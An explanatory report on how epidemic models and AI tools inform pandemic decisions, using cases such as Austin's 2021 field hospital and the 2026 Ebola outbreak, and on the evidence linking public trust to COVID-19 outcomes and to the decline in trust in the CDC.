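# Public trust and human judgement when AI systems inform pandemic policy

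## How does an AI system come to inform a pandemic decision?

During an epidemic, governments decide when to close schools and businesses, whom to test at the border, who gets a scarce vaccine first and how many hospital beds to prepare. Health authorities advise on these measures or order them. They include ministries, national agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and local health departments. Much of their advice rests on calculations. An algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output, including a points formula that a clerk could work through on paper. "AI system" is a narrower term for software that learns from data or generates text to produce predictions, rankings, summaries or recommendations. An epidemic model describes mathematically how an infection spreads, and modellers use it to make forecasts or compare policies.

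Many of the tools governments used against COVID-19 were epidemic models or simple formulas that few people would call AI today. AI was still playing a limited role when the pandemic began, according to *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, a primer for public health professionals (McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler, 2024). One decision from that period shows where these models and formulas fit into policymaking.

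### Opening a field hospital in Austin

In January 2021 the city of Austin, Texas, turned part of its convention center into a hospital for COVID-19 patients. The data behind the decision came from area hospitals, which reported their daily admissions, discharges and deaths, and from a company called SafeGraph, whose phone location records showed how long people stayed at home and how often they went to bars, restaurants or schools. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) explains why the city's task force preferred admissions to confirmed cases. Case counts rise and fall with the amount of testing. Admissions also correlated at 0.94 with the number of intensive-care patients six days later (1 would be a perfect correlation), while case counts correlated at 0.68 with the number five days later.

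The forecast came from an epidemic model that moves a simulated population between compartments: susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered, with further ones for hospital patients and the dead. The speed of the flow depends on a transmission rate β, which the modellers tied to people's movements:

β(t) = β(0) · exp[b₁(t)·PC₁(t) + b₂(t)·PC₂(t) + Z(t)]

PC₁ and PC₂ are two summary measures of eight kinds of phone data. The weights b₁ and b₂ can change from day to day, because a trip to the shops spreads less infection with a mask than without one. Z accounts for whatever movement does not explain. The team ran 1,000 simulations forward from the latest estimates and published projections three weeks ahead. The program is not sharply distinct from AI, because it estimates some of its numbers from data, but epidemiologists wrote its rules of infection by hand.

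A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, while a scenario is an estimate of what would happen under stated assumptions. The same model can produce both. In late December 2020, modellers at UT Austin (2020) projected hospitalisations to mid-January under three hypothetical levels of transmission from holiday gatherings.

The next step was expert advice from Mark Escott, the interim health authority for Austin and Travis County, who said on 6 January that he expected local intensive care units to be full by 15 January. Community Impact (2021), a local newspaper, reported that he drew on the university's data. He prefaced his view on when to open the site with "my guess". He had reason to be cautious, because the city had prepared the same site during the previous summer's surge and it received no patients.

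Local officials made their decision on 9 January. Escott's deputy, Jason Pickett, said they now believed it was "inevitable" that the region's hospitals would exceed capacity, according to the Associated Press (2021). Three days later, Governor Greg Abbott announced the opening of the alternate care site, with 25 beds, in a press release from the Office of the Texas Governor, *State Of Texas Establishes Alternate Care Site In Austin* (2021). He named the partner agencies but did not mention a forecast, so anyone who heard only that announcement would not have known that a model played a part.

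The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked on the day of the governor's announcement, at 190 against an estimated capacity of 200. The field hospital went on to treat 215 people, for 12 days on average, before it closed on 20 March, according to KVUE's *COVID-19 alternate care site at Austin Convention Center discharges final patient*. Fox and colleagues found that their model tended to overestimate demand at the peaks. They offer the plausible explanation that residents changed their behaviour after city leaders publicised the gloomy forecasts and tightened the rules, so demand was lower than projected.

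Even a perfect forecast of beds would not have been enough to decide what to do. When the next surge came in August 2021, the region had six staffed intensive-care beds left, but the city did not reopen its field hospital. McGlinchy (2021) reports in *Last time Covid cases surged, Austin opened a field hospital* that this time the hospitals had room but lacked nurses.

Algorithms also helped design the city's alert system, which had coloured stages, each with its own restrictions. The stage changed when the seven-day average of admissions crossed a threshold. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program chose the thresholds by searching for the set that imposed the smallest total burden while keeping intensive care within capacity in at least 95% of simulations. The program counted a day in each stage as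 ten times the burden of a day in the next milder one. That factor of ten is a judgement about how much restrictions burden a community, but few residents would look for it in the mathematics. The state had a cruder rule that used no model. Limits on restaurants and elective surgery took effect once COVID-19 patients made up more than 15% of a region's hospital patients for seven days running.

### Four uses

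Governments used epidemic models during the COVID-19 pandemic to forecast and compare scenarios. In South Africa, model outputs informed decisions on beds, staff, oxygen, mortuary containers and the health budget, according to *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning*. Researchers are now using AI both to write forecasting programs and to operate epidemic models. For *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Google researchers had an AI system write forecasting programs and tested them on COVID-19 hospital admissions from the 2024/25 season. The result had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC-coordinated forecast, which combines forecasts from many teams (lower is better). The test was retrospective, so no official had to act on the output. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (2026) presents a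 framework in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, operate the epidemic model.

Detecting outbreaks comes earlier in the process. On 30 December 2019 ProMED, an email-based alert network, passed on posts from the Chinese site Weibo about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. McKee and colleagues note that people still curate ProMED by hand, and the case for AI is that there are now more news, social media and clinic reports than they can handle. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of the World Health Organization (WHO)'s Africa office credits "epidemic intelligence", which covers more than AI, with cutting detection time from seven days to two. The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo is a counterexample. By the calculation in Straight Arrow News' *How Congo's latest Ebola outbreak unfolded*,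 if the patients who fell ill on 24 April were the first, local health workers and officials took 11 days to report the cluster to the WHO and 21 to identify the virus.

Algorithms affect individuals most directly when they rank people or places for scarce resources. Some rankings are very simple. Texas put frontline health workers and residents of long-term care homes first for vaccines, followed by people over 65 and anyone over 16 with an underlying condition, according to KUT's *Austin Health Officials Ready Alternate Care Site At Convention Center* (2021). Greece ran a much more complex system in 2020 that used test results to learn which arriving travellers to test. AI that matches patients to beds or oxygen had not gone beyond virtual simulations when McKee and colleagues reviewed it.

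Summarising evidence with language models is the newest use. FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward 'agentic' uses* reports that CDC staff often spend three or four hours learning about a subject, and that the agency now has a "deep research" tool that searches literature, data and policy documents for them. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that a situation report in the Ebola response now takes an hour instead of a day. Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave* adds that the response used Anthropic's Claude to process field workers' digitised notes, and that the account draws on a report by Anthropic. The time saved is not a measure of whether the reports contain more or fewer mistakes.

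There is little evidence on how well any of this works in ordinary practice. Harrison (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, screened 5,400 records for accounts of real use outside outbreaks, in settings relevant to high-income countries, and found eight.

That scarcity is one reason to take the older evidence on epidemic models and formulas seriously, but a better one is that the position of the people involved has changed less than the software. A mayor cannot check a curve of projected admissions, whether an epidemiologist or an AI system wrote the program, and a resident whom a formula puts at the back of a queue has the same complaint either way. The older evidence is less informative about language models. An expert can find the fault in a scoring formula by reading it line by line, but a language model can state something false in fluent prose, a danger that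 *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) raises about its use in emergencies. Studies of bed forecasts cannot show how well officials would spot such false statements.

### Whose trust, and in what

Trust is the willingness to rely on a person, organisation or tool that one cannot fully check. Trustworthiness means deserving that trust. Either can exist without the other, so people may reject advice that deserves their trust. In allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026), a doctor who worked on the Ebola response in Sierra Leone in 2015 recalls that some families buried relatives in secret despite sound warnings about infection. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a decision was properly made and that they should follow it, even if they dislike it. A restaurant owner may think a closure foolish and still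 accept it because the city published the threshold in advance and kept to it.

The public's trust in a health authority is separate from officials' trust in a tool, but people often present evidence for one as evidence for the other. Fox and colleagues believe that their dashboard became a "trusted, daily touchstone" for Austin's leaders and residents. They base this on discussions with the task force, the media, hospitals, schools and community groups, and the paper's authors include Escott and the mayor. This is decent evidence that officials trusted the model, but weak evidence about residents.

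Officials can trust an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of a person's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina* reports interviews with decision makers, a few of whom valued models as a "gut check" on what they already believed. An official who uses a model this way may trust its results when they match those beliefs and ignore them otherwise.

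Austin also shows how trying to keep public trust can conflict with deserving it. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, and the modellers calculated that the strictest alert stages should start earlier. The city held back the new thresholds until admissions began to climb. Yang and colleagues write that it did this "to avoid undermining public trust". The city did leave time to explain the change before the new triggers were needed, but in the meantime residents were relying on published numbers that officials knew were out of date.

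### How much the person does

People made the Austin bed decision, using the model's forecast as advice. The forecast had no effect until Escott and his colleagues acted on it, and they could weigh it against anything else they knew.

A tighter arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, requires a person to review and approve each output before it takes effect. The reviewer can also change the output, and setting aside the system's recommendation is called an override. Campbell (2026) gives an invented example in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*. A state health department forecasts demand for beds during the influenza season, and epidemiologists check every forecast before it goes to the governor's office. Midway through the season, a more severe strain appears. The model, which learned from milder years, predicts too few patients, and the reviewers notice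 within 48 hours and adjust the figures by hand. Because the example is invented, experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers would catch such errors.

Under the loosest form of human oversight, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Texas 15% rule worked roughly this way, since hospital figures triggered restrictions without a new decision and the governor could change the order if he disliked the result.

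Data are scarcest at the start of an emergency, when decisions matter most, and the shortage limits the reviewer as much as the model. In August 2026, between 60% and 70% of new Ebola cases in Congo were among people nobody had been monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *Exhausted health workers in Congo struggle to keep up*. A forecast built on those records would have the same gap, and an epidemiologist asked to approve it would have little else to compare it with.

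Time is also short. Escott's warning of 6 January gave the city nine days. At that pace, someone who must approve a stream of outputs has less time to check each one, and someone who only monitors the system may learn of an error too late to stop it. Fox and colleagues put the delay from infection to hospital admission at 11 or 12 days, so the effects of a mistaken decision to relax restrictions would hardly show in the admissions figures for well over a week.

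Campbell describes how, once an emergency is large or visible enough, elected officials take over, or at least join in, decisions that health or emergency experts would normally make. Voters will hold those officials responsible, and sometimes only the officials have the legal power to act. In every US state, the governor can declare an emergency, redirect money and suspend laws. Few elected officials have any training in public health. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* recounts that policymakers in Hawaii saw a widely reported model and asked whether they could base decisions on it. Some of them put the question to technical experts first.

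The move can also leave the person who sees a problem unable to fix it. KUT reported that on 6 January Escott said the state's reduced occupancy limits for shops and restaurants were "clearly not working", and that his department could recommend nothing more under state law and the governor's orders. The 15% rule took effect in Austin four days later.

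## Did public trust change the course of COVID-19?

The restrictions that took effect in Austin in January 2021 could slow the virus only if people followed them, and the city could not inspect every home. Many researchers therefore expected fewer infections where people trusted the government that made the rules, or trusted one another to follow them. Pollsters measure trust in government by asking people how much confidence they have in it, and interpersonal trust by asking whether "most people can be trusted". Neither question is about epidemic models or AI, so the answers describe how trusting the public was, whatever tools officials used.

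### The 177-country comparison

The best-known evidence comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in The Lancet. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021 to learn why infection rates differed so much and whether anything within a government's control explained the differences.

Raw rates would have been a poor guide, because some countries had a harder winter or more crowded cities. The team therefore estimated what each country's rate would have been under globally average conditions. They adjusted for the season, population density, income per head, the share of people living below 100 metres, and the number of local bat species that carry related viruses (a rough proxy for earlier exposure). In simplified form:

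log I*(c) = log I(c) − Σₖ βₖ · [log xₖ(c) − log x̄ₖ]

I(c) is the number of infections per person in country c, and I*(c) is the standardised version. xₖ(c) is the country's value for factor k, x̄ₖ is the global mean, and βₖ is the estimated strength of the relationship between that factor and infections. If crowded countries tend to have more infections, the formula lowers a crowded country's rate to make the comparison fair. These background factors explained little, and about 61% of the variation between countries remained unexplained even after the team accounted for trust.

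They then compared the standardised rates with 28 indicators, one at a time, including the Global Health Security (GHS) Index and the Joint External Evaluation, which score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Because some results in 28 tests will look significant by chance, they required a p-value below 0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05. Neither preparedness score predicted infections. Countries with more trust in government, more interpersonal trust or less corruption had fewer infections. Trust in science made no significant difference, and no form of trust predicted the share of infected people who died.

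To show the size of the pattern, the team calculated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. They estimated that global infections would have been 12.9% lower if trust in government had reached that level (95% uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8) and 40.3% lower if interpersonal trust had (24.3 to 51.4). The global rate was 433 infections per 1,000 people, so these are reductions of about 56 and 174 per 1,000. The two reductions cannot be added together because the team calculated each without accounting for the other.

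Both estimates hold only if the associations are causal, meaning that raising trust and changing nothing else would have lowered infections. If more equal societies have both more trust and better sick pay, and only the sick pay keeps infected people at home, then a campaign that raised trust would prevent no infections. Bollyky and colleagues state that their study was not designed to identify causes.

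The infection figures are themselves model estimates. Nobody counted infections, so the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington inferred them from deaths, hospital records, reported cases and antibody surveys. Its estimate for Afghanistan is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 507 to 1,111.

The finding about preparedness is less certain than the finding about trust. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, found that better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths after adjustment for under-reporting and age. A well-prepared country counts more of its dead, which makes it look worse in the official figures. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that, with income held constant, higher Global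 Health Security (GHS) Index scores had no clear relationship with reported death rates 300 days into each country's epidemic. After correction for missing data and age, a 10% higher score went with 10.3% fewer deaths, though the interval just reached zero. The relationship also changed over time in major EU countries and the UK, where Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation between preparedness and death rates of +0.52 early in the pandemic and −0.55 by July 2021.

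Under-reporting cannot be the whole explanation, since Bollyky and colleagues had corrected for it too. They had also adjusted for national income, and rich countries can buy some of their preparedness. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that higher GHS scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The association was weaker when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. It would be too strong to conclude that trust mattered and preparedness did not.

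### Rich countries, states and counties

Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, looked at deaths in 35 countries, 31 of them members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. With hospital beds and wealth inequality held constant, each extra percentage point of people who trusted their government was associated with about 23 fewer deaths per million by the end of September 2021, and each extra point of interpersonal trust with about 15 fewer. The model explained just under half of the variation in deaths. When he left out the four countries outside the OECD, the result for interpersonal trust was statistically significant at the usual level, but the result for trust in government no longer was.

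Casey also compared his predictions with what happened in each country, which earlier studies had not done. The predictions were close for Chile, France and Poland, but far too high for deaths in Australia, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. Four of these five are islands and South Korea's only land border is with the North, so all five could close their borders more easily than Poland could. A government that can do this may depend less on its citizens' trust. A briefing by New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports a similar exception for preparedness, which predicted lower excess mortality in non-island places but not on islands.

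Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences. Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, standardised deaths in the US states for age and chronic illness. States one standard deviation above the average in interpersonal trust had 12.9% fewer deaths (4.6 to 20.4), which matches the global figure for trust in government only by coincidence. Poverty had a larger association, with each standard deviation associated with 23.3% more deaths. Because the team tested these factors separately, part of the apparent benefit of trust may reflect lower poverty.

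*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Marziali, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) compared 374 counties, adjusting for income, inequality, health insurance, age, race, population density and voting. Counties with more trust still had fewer deaths, which is evidence against the view that trust is only a proxy for wealth. But the association was small. A county where everybody trusted others would have had only 0.25 fewer deaths per 1,000 residents by October 2021 than a county where nobody did. For comparison, the whole country had lost about 3.7 people per 1,000 by July 2022. The trust scores were also rough, because they were based on an average of about 29 survey respondents per county.

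### From trust to fewer infections

The proposed mechanism is that people who trust a health authority believe its advice, so they follow it and accept a vaccine when one arrives. As a result, fewer of them catch the virus and fewer die. In this account, interpersonal trust also encourages people to follow the advice, because wearing a mask or cancelling a party seems more worthwhile to someone who expects their neighbours to make the same effort.

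There is some direct evidence that trust makes people believe health advice. In the multi-country survey *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, people who trusted national and local institutions were more likely to think that masks and distancing worked, and they complied more. Trust in national political leaders predicted neither, so advice may be less persuasive coming from a prime minister than from a health agency.

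The most studied link between public trust and the course of COVID-19 is compliance, and the results are uneven. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies and found small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as compliance and vaccination. Allowing for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, made no important difference. Yet *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis*, a review of 151 studies covering 62 countries, concludes that the positive relationship is "not self-evident".

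Who gives the advice seems to matter too. Gill, Thorpe and colleagues (2026), in *Association between trusted sources of information and COVID-19 protective behaviors*, surveyed 598 residents of New York public housing in 2022 and 2023. About 95% trusted doctors, but those who did were no more likely to wear masks or take tests. The survey included too few people who didn't trust doctors to have much chance of detecting a difference. Young adults who trusted a faith leader were 1.91 times as likely as others to wear a mask at large social events. Older adults who trusted the US government were 1.34 times as likely to wear one in restaurants. The analysis includes 112 such comparisons, so five or six would be statistically significant at the usual threshold by chance, and no single ratio deserves much weight.

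Trust can also make people careless. Casey describes a study of 107 countries in which trust in other people appeared to worsen the death toll, perhaps because people saw less need for precautions among those they trusted. Many of the surveys also rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and people who trust the government may be keener to say they followed the rules. Phone records avoid this problem. In the 177-country study, they showed that movement fell more in countries with less corruption, but the team reports no such relationship for either kind of trust.

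The evidence linking trust to vaccination is firmer. Among richer countries, where supply was not the main obstacle, Bollyky and colleagues found higher coverage in those with more trust in government or more interpersonal trust. US states with more interpersonal trust also had higher coverage. Devine and colleagues report that trust in health authorities predicts vaccination better than trust in government does. However, vaccination cannot fully explain the association between trust and infections, which was already present in the first ten months of the pandemic, before most people could get a dose.

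**Infections and deaths.** In the comparison of states, mask use, reduced movement and vaccination were each associated with fewer infections, but only vaccination was associated with fewer deaths. If the relationship is causal, Alabama would have had 35% fewer deaths (uncertainty interval 1% to 61%) with Vermont's vaccine coverage. Clinical trials had already shown that the vaccines prevent illness, so the evidence for that effect does not depend on comparisons between states.

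The 177-country study found no difference between high-trust and low-trust countries in the share of infected people who died. If trust raises vaccination, and vaccination protects infected people from dying, that share should have been smaller in high-trust countries. The study may not show this because its data stop in September 2021, and many of the infections in it happened before vaccines were widely available.

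### Cause or coincidence?

Low interpersonal trust is highly correlated with income inequality and corruption in the 177-country data. Either could increase the spread of a virus independently of trust, because people on low wages often cannot work from home and corrupt officials may divert money meant for tests. Casey's results suggest that inequality had an independent effect early on. Until mid-November 2020, countries with greater wealth inequality had more deaths even after he accounted for trust, but the relationship then disappeared.

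Trust in government may be a result of success against the virus as well as a cause of it. *Trust as a catalyst* describes the two as reinforcing each other, and Casey cites a cross-country study in which people trusted their governments less where more people had died. In the first weeks, though, bad news could increase trust. *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021) draws on a Dutch household survey from March 2020 and argues that fear of rapidly rising cases rallied people around their institutions. Trust would look less useful than it was in a survey taken at that moment, and more useful than it was in one taken after a well-managed year.

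Trust also changed quickly enough for the month of a survey to matter. In an English panel of 1,899 smartphone users, the share who trusted the government to control the virus rose from 28% in January 2021 to 44% in March, according to *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*. Bollyky and colleagues used trust surveys from 2017 to 2021, so some of the answers may reflect the pandemic itself. Casey chose older measures for this reason, and Marziali and colleagues used answers from 2002 to 2018. Both still found that higher trust was associated with fewer deaths, so reverse causation is unlikely to explain the whole association. Using older surveys does not rule out inequality or corruption as explanations, since both also predate the virus.

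The best way to account for lasting differences between people is to follow the same people over time. Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2021), in *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines*, did this with 51,600 UK adults during the first three months of lockdown. They found that people tended to comply slightly more when their confidence in government rose above its usual level. Upbringing and other stable traits cannot explain this association, because each person is compared with themselves. *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour* also followed people over time, and found that those with more trust in their government were slower to give up precautions. That result compares different people, so it is weaker evidence that trust affects compliance.

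Comparing regions within a country can also help, since the national government announces the same rules to all of them. *Trust as a catalyst* cites research from Italy in which people in high-trust regions responded to the government's appeals by going out less. But regions differ in more than trust, and researchers can't assign trust to them at random.

The small effects on individuals could be consistent with the 40.3% estimate, because differences in transmission compound with each round of infection. If each infected person infects 1.1 others, 100 cases in one round grow to about 259 ten rounds later. If caution cuts transmission by 14%, to 0.95, they shrink to about 60, roughly a quarter as many. A modest change in behaviour could therefore matter a great deal to a country. Trust probably did reduce infections, mainly through compliance and later through vaccination, but nobody has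 a reliable estimate of how much. The 40.3% describes a pattern across countries, and a government should not expect to gain that much by winning people's trust.

### Burials in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

National averages don't show individual people refusing to cooperate. Such refusals have been easier to see in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. There is no approved vaccine for this species of the virus, so control depends heavily on what people are willing to do. Surveys from earlier Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and Congo, cited by Bollyky and colleagues, found that people who trusted the government were more likely to follow its measures.

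The hardest measure to accept is that trained teams bury the dead, because bodies remain infectious, and relatives may not wash or touch them as custom requires. ABC News' *Congo's Ebola burial teams battle community anger, fatigue and fear of infection* (2026) describes the funeral of a 36-year-old chorister in Bunia. Her mother had been allowed to see the body only through a hospital window, and could not touch the coffin.

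In May, officials in Rwampara refused to give a young man's body to his family, and a crowd burned down the Ebola treatment centre. Its six patients had to move to a hospital, according to Straight Arrow's *Protesters torch Ebola facility after dispute over burial practices sparks violence*. Elsewhere, residents set fire to a tent run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières after the authorities banned large wakes and took charge of burials. Eighteen people with suspected Ebola left the site, according to three public health researchers in an article republished by allAfrica (2026). allAfrica's *Faith, Fear and Trust* (2026) describes another village where people threatened to call in armed rebels if a burial team stayed.

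An attack in the town of Katana on 1 June comes closest to showing how resistance can lead to infection. Residents forced a burial team to abandon a coffin, and community members then handled the body themselves. The Straits Times' *Congo reports attack on Ebola burial team as cases rise* notes that neither the health ministry nor a local hospital official specified what had triggered the attack. Some relatives of other victims had questioned the cause of death, which is distrust. But a mother can believe the doctors and still want to hold her daughter. Her case would be a problem of legitimacy, which more information about the virus would not solve. The WHO's 2014 protocol for safe burials addresses this problem by stating that no burial should begin until the family agrees.

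Resistance is only one reason the outbreak has grown. Late detection, conflict and weak health services have also helped it spread, according to The Straits Times' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. By mid-November, teams were safely burying almost 90% of the people whose deaths were registered, according to a joint statement by UN agencies and their partners in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Yet there were still 400 to 500 new cases a week, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths were happening in communities, a sign that health workers were finding infections too late.

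## Why did trust in health authorities fall?

Families in Congo judged burial teams who had come to their own village, whereas most Americans never deal with the CDC in person. Even so, Americans' trust in the CDC has fallen a long way since 2020. Pollsters have tracked that trust in unusual detail, although they have asked several different questions about it.

### Two falls in the United States

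Trust first fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, Melchinger, Omer and colleagues (2025) asked adults to rate their confidence in health bodies from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as high confidence. The share with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% in early February 2020 to 68% in May 2020 and 56% in June 2022. It was 60% in September 2024, a rise small enough to be due to chance. More than half of the loss happened in the first three months, before there was a vaccine, so disputes over vaccination are unlikely to explain that part of it.

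Trust fell a second time after the change of federal government in January 2025. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reported that 50% of adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations in spring 2026, down from 77% a year earlier. The share who trusted them "a great deal" dropped from 38% to 12%, while the share who trusted them "somewhat" hardly changed.

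Americans' ratings of the CDC have fallen twice since 2019, according to Gallup polls reported in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026). The share of adults who rated the agency's work as excellent or good fell from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021. It stayed at about 40% until 2024, then fell to 31% in 2025 and 26% in September 2026, the lowest since the series began in 2003. In the 2026 poll, 44% rated the agency's work as poor. Only about 600 people answered the question, so the latest five-point drop could be partly chance, but the drop since 2024 is too large to be explained by chance alone.

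The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) also found trust at its lowest since the pandemic. In its January poll, 47% of adults trusted the CDC to provide reliable vaccine information.

These pollsters were measuring different things:

| Poll | What people rated | Answers counted as positive | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melchinger and colleagues | Their confidence in the CDC | 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 672 to 856 adults per survey, from online panels |
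| Harvard and de Beaumont | Their trust in the CDC's recommendations to improve health | "A great deal" or "somewhat" | 3,343 adults in 2025 and 2,205 in 2026 |
| KFF | Their trust in the CDC to provide reliable vaccine information | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" | 1,426 adults in January 2026 |
| Gallup (2024) | The job the CDC is doing | "Excellent" or "good" | 1,000 adults in September 2026, about 600 of them for the CDC question |

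Joining results from different polls into one trend line would be a mistake. In 2022 the CDC scored 74% in a Harvard poll in February, 56% in a survey by Melchinger and colleagues in June, and 41% in a Gallup poll. Much of that gap probably comes from the wording, since a lukewarm supporter can answer "somewhat" in the Harvard poll but may choose a 3 in the Melchinger survey. Joining the 60% from September 2024 to the 77% from spring 2025 would suggest a surge in trust that no single series shows.

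Even one pollster's figures may not be comparable if the question changes. KFF's trust figures of 85% from March 2020 and 47% from 2026 often appear together, but the first question was about the coronavirus and the second was about vaccines, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Public trust in CDC wanes in wake of vaccine schedule changes* shows. The Harvard series began only in February 2022, after most of the first fall, so its steady figures of about 75% through 2025 aren't evidence that the pandemic left trust unharmed.

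### The reasons people gave

Harvard researchers asked 4,208 adults in February 2022 why they trusted or distrusted health agencies. According to Medical Xpress' *Trust in public health agencies during COVID-19* (2023), people with high trust valued agencies more for clear, science-based recommendations and practical help, such as tests and vaccines, than for success in controlling the virus. An agency could therefore keep some people's trust through a winter when the virus spread widely if they thought its advice was honest.

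People with less trust in the agencies mostly believed that politics or corporations had influenced the recommendations, or that the advice conflicted. Those who trusted the agencies "somewhat" mainly cited conflicting advice and political influence. Those with little or no trust had more complaints, including that the recommendations went "too far", and many had limited trust in government generally. Clearer advice might restore trust among those who trusted the agencies somewhat, but it would do little for people who object to the government giving such advice at all.

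Some of the conflicting advice was unavoidable because health authorities changed their recommendations as scientists learned more about the virus. De Maria, Branda and colleagues (2026), in *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, argue that many people took these changes for incompetence or a hidden agenda, especially because experts were disputing masks and booster doses in public. Their article is a narrative review of studies they chose by judgement, so it is better evidence that this explanation is plausible than that it accounts for much of the fall in trust.

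By 2026 the complaints were more about the people in charge. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll reported in HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026), 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs influenced recommendations too much, and 60% agreed that federal health agencies made too many decisions without following standard processes. Only 38% thought the agencies based their recommendations on the best available scientific evidence.

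Both complaints refer to real events. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Most of their replacements were more sceptical of vaccines, according to TechTarget's *47% of patients trust CDC, down from start of RFK Jr. tenure*. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of diseases covered by the routine childhood vaccine schedule from 17 to 11.

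Agreement with a criticism doesn't prove that it caused the distrust. The pollsters read people a set of statements, and someone who already dislikes an agency will probably agree with most of the unflattering ones. But political influence was also a leading complaint in 2022, under a different president and among different people.

### The parties changed places

Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. Gallup had recorded an earlier drop among Republicans, with the share who rated the CDC's work as excellent or good falling from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. Among Democrats, that share fell from 65% in 2024 to 20% in 2026.

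Some of the people who lost trust in the CDC were probably reacting to who was in charge. If everyone had applied the same standard of good method, the changes of 2025 should have moved trust in the same direction in both parties. Many people also knew little about the details of those changes. When KFF asked in January 2026, only about half of the public had heard of the new childhood vaccine schedule.

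But a Democrat who objects to the removal of an entire scientific committee is objecting to how the agency reaches its decisions. A Republican who thought the old committee was too close to vaccine companies could share that concern and see the removal as an improvement.

Loyalty to leaders also doesn't explain why Republicans' trust in the CDC's recommendations rose by only four points, even though their party was back in charge of the agency. In Gallup's poll, 32% of Republicans rated the CDC's work highly in 2026, less than half the share in 2019, when Donald Trump was also president. The pandemic's damage to their trust seems to have persisted after the officials they blamed for it had left.

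The reversal also depends on what the poll asked. When KFF asked about vaccine information in January 2026, 55% of Democrats trusted the CDC, compared with 43% of Republicans. Two months later, the Harvard and de Beaumont poll asked about health recommendations in general, and trust was 33 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Perhaps many Republicans liked the new dietary guidelines, which were popular in both parties, but still doubted what the agency said about vaccines.

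In a survey of 1,650 adults in February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found significantly more confidence in career scientists at the CDC and other federal health agencies than in the leaders of those agencies. Leaders probably affect trust strongly, partly because people expect them to change the agencies' methods. Polls cannot separate the effect of new leaders from the effect of new methods, because both changed in the same year.

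### A lockdown journey in England

In Britain, one scandal gave researchers a better chance to identify a cause. On 22 May 2020, two newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, one of the prime minister's senior advisers, had travelled 420 km to stay on his family's estate when lockdown rules forbade the trip. He took his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Other prominent people who had broken the rules promptly apologised and resigned, but Cummings did not.

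In *The Cummings effect*, Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) analysed 220,755 responses from 40,597 people, who rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7 between 24 April and 11 June. Confidence in England began to drop on the day of the reports about Cummings and fell most steeply around 25 May, when he made a televised statement. It had not recovered by 17 June.

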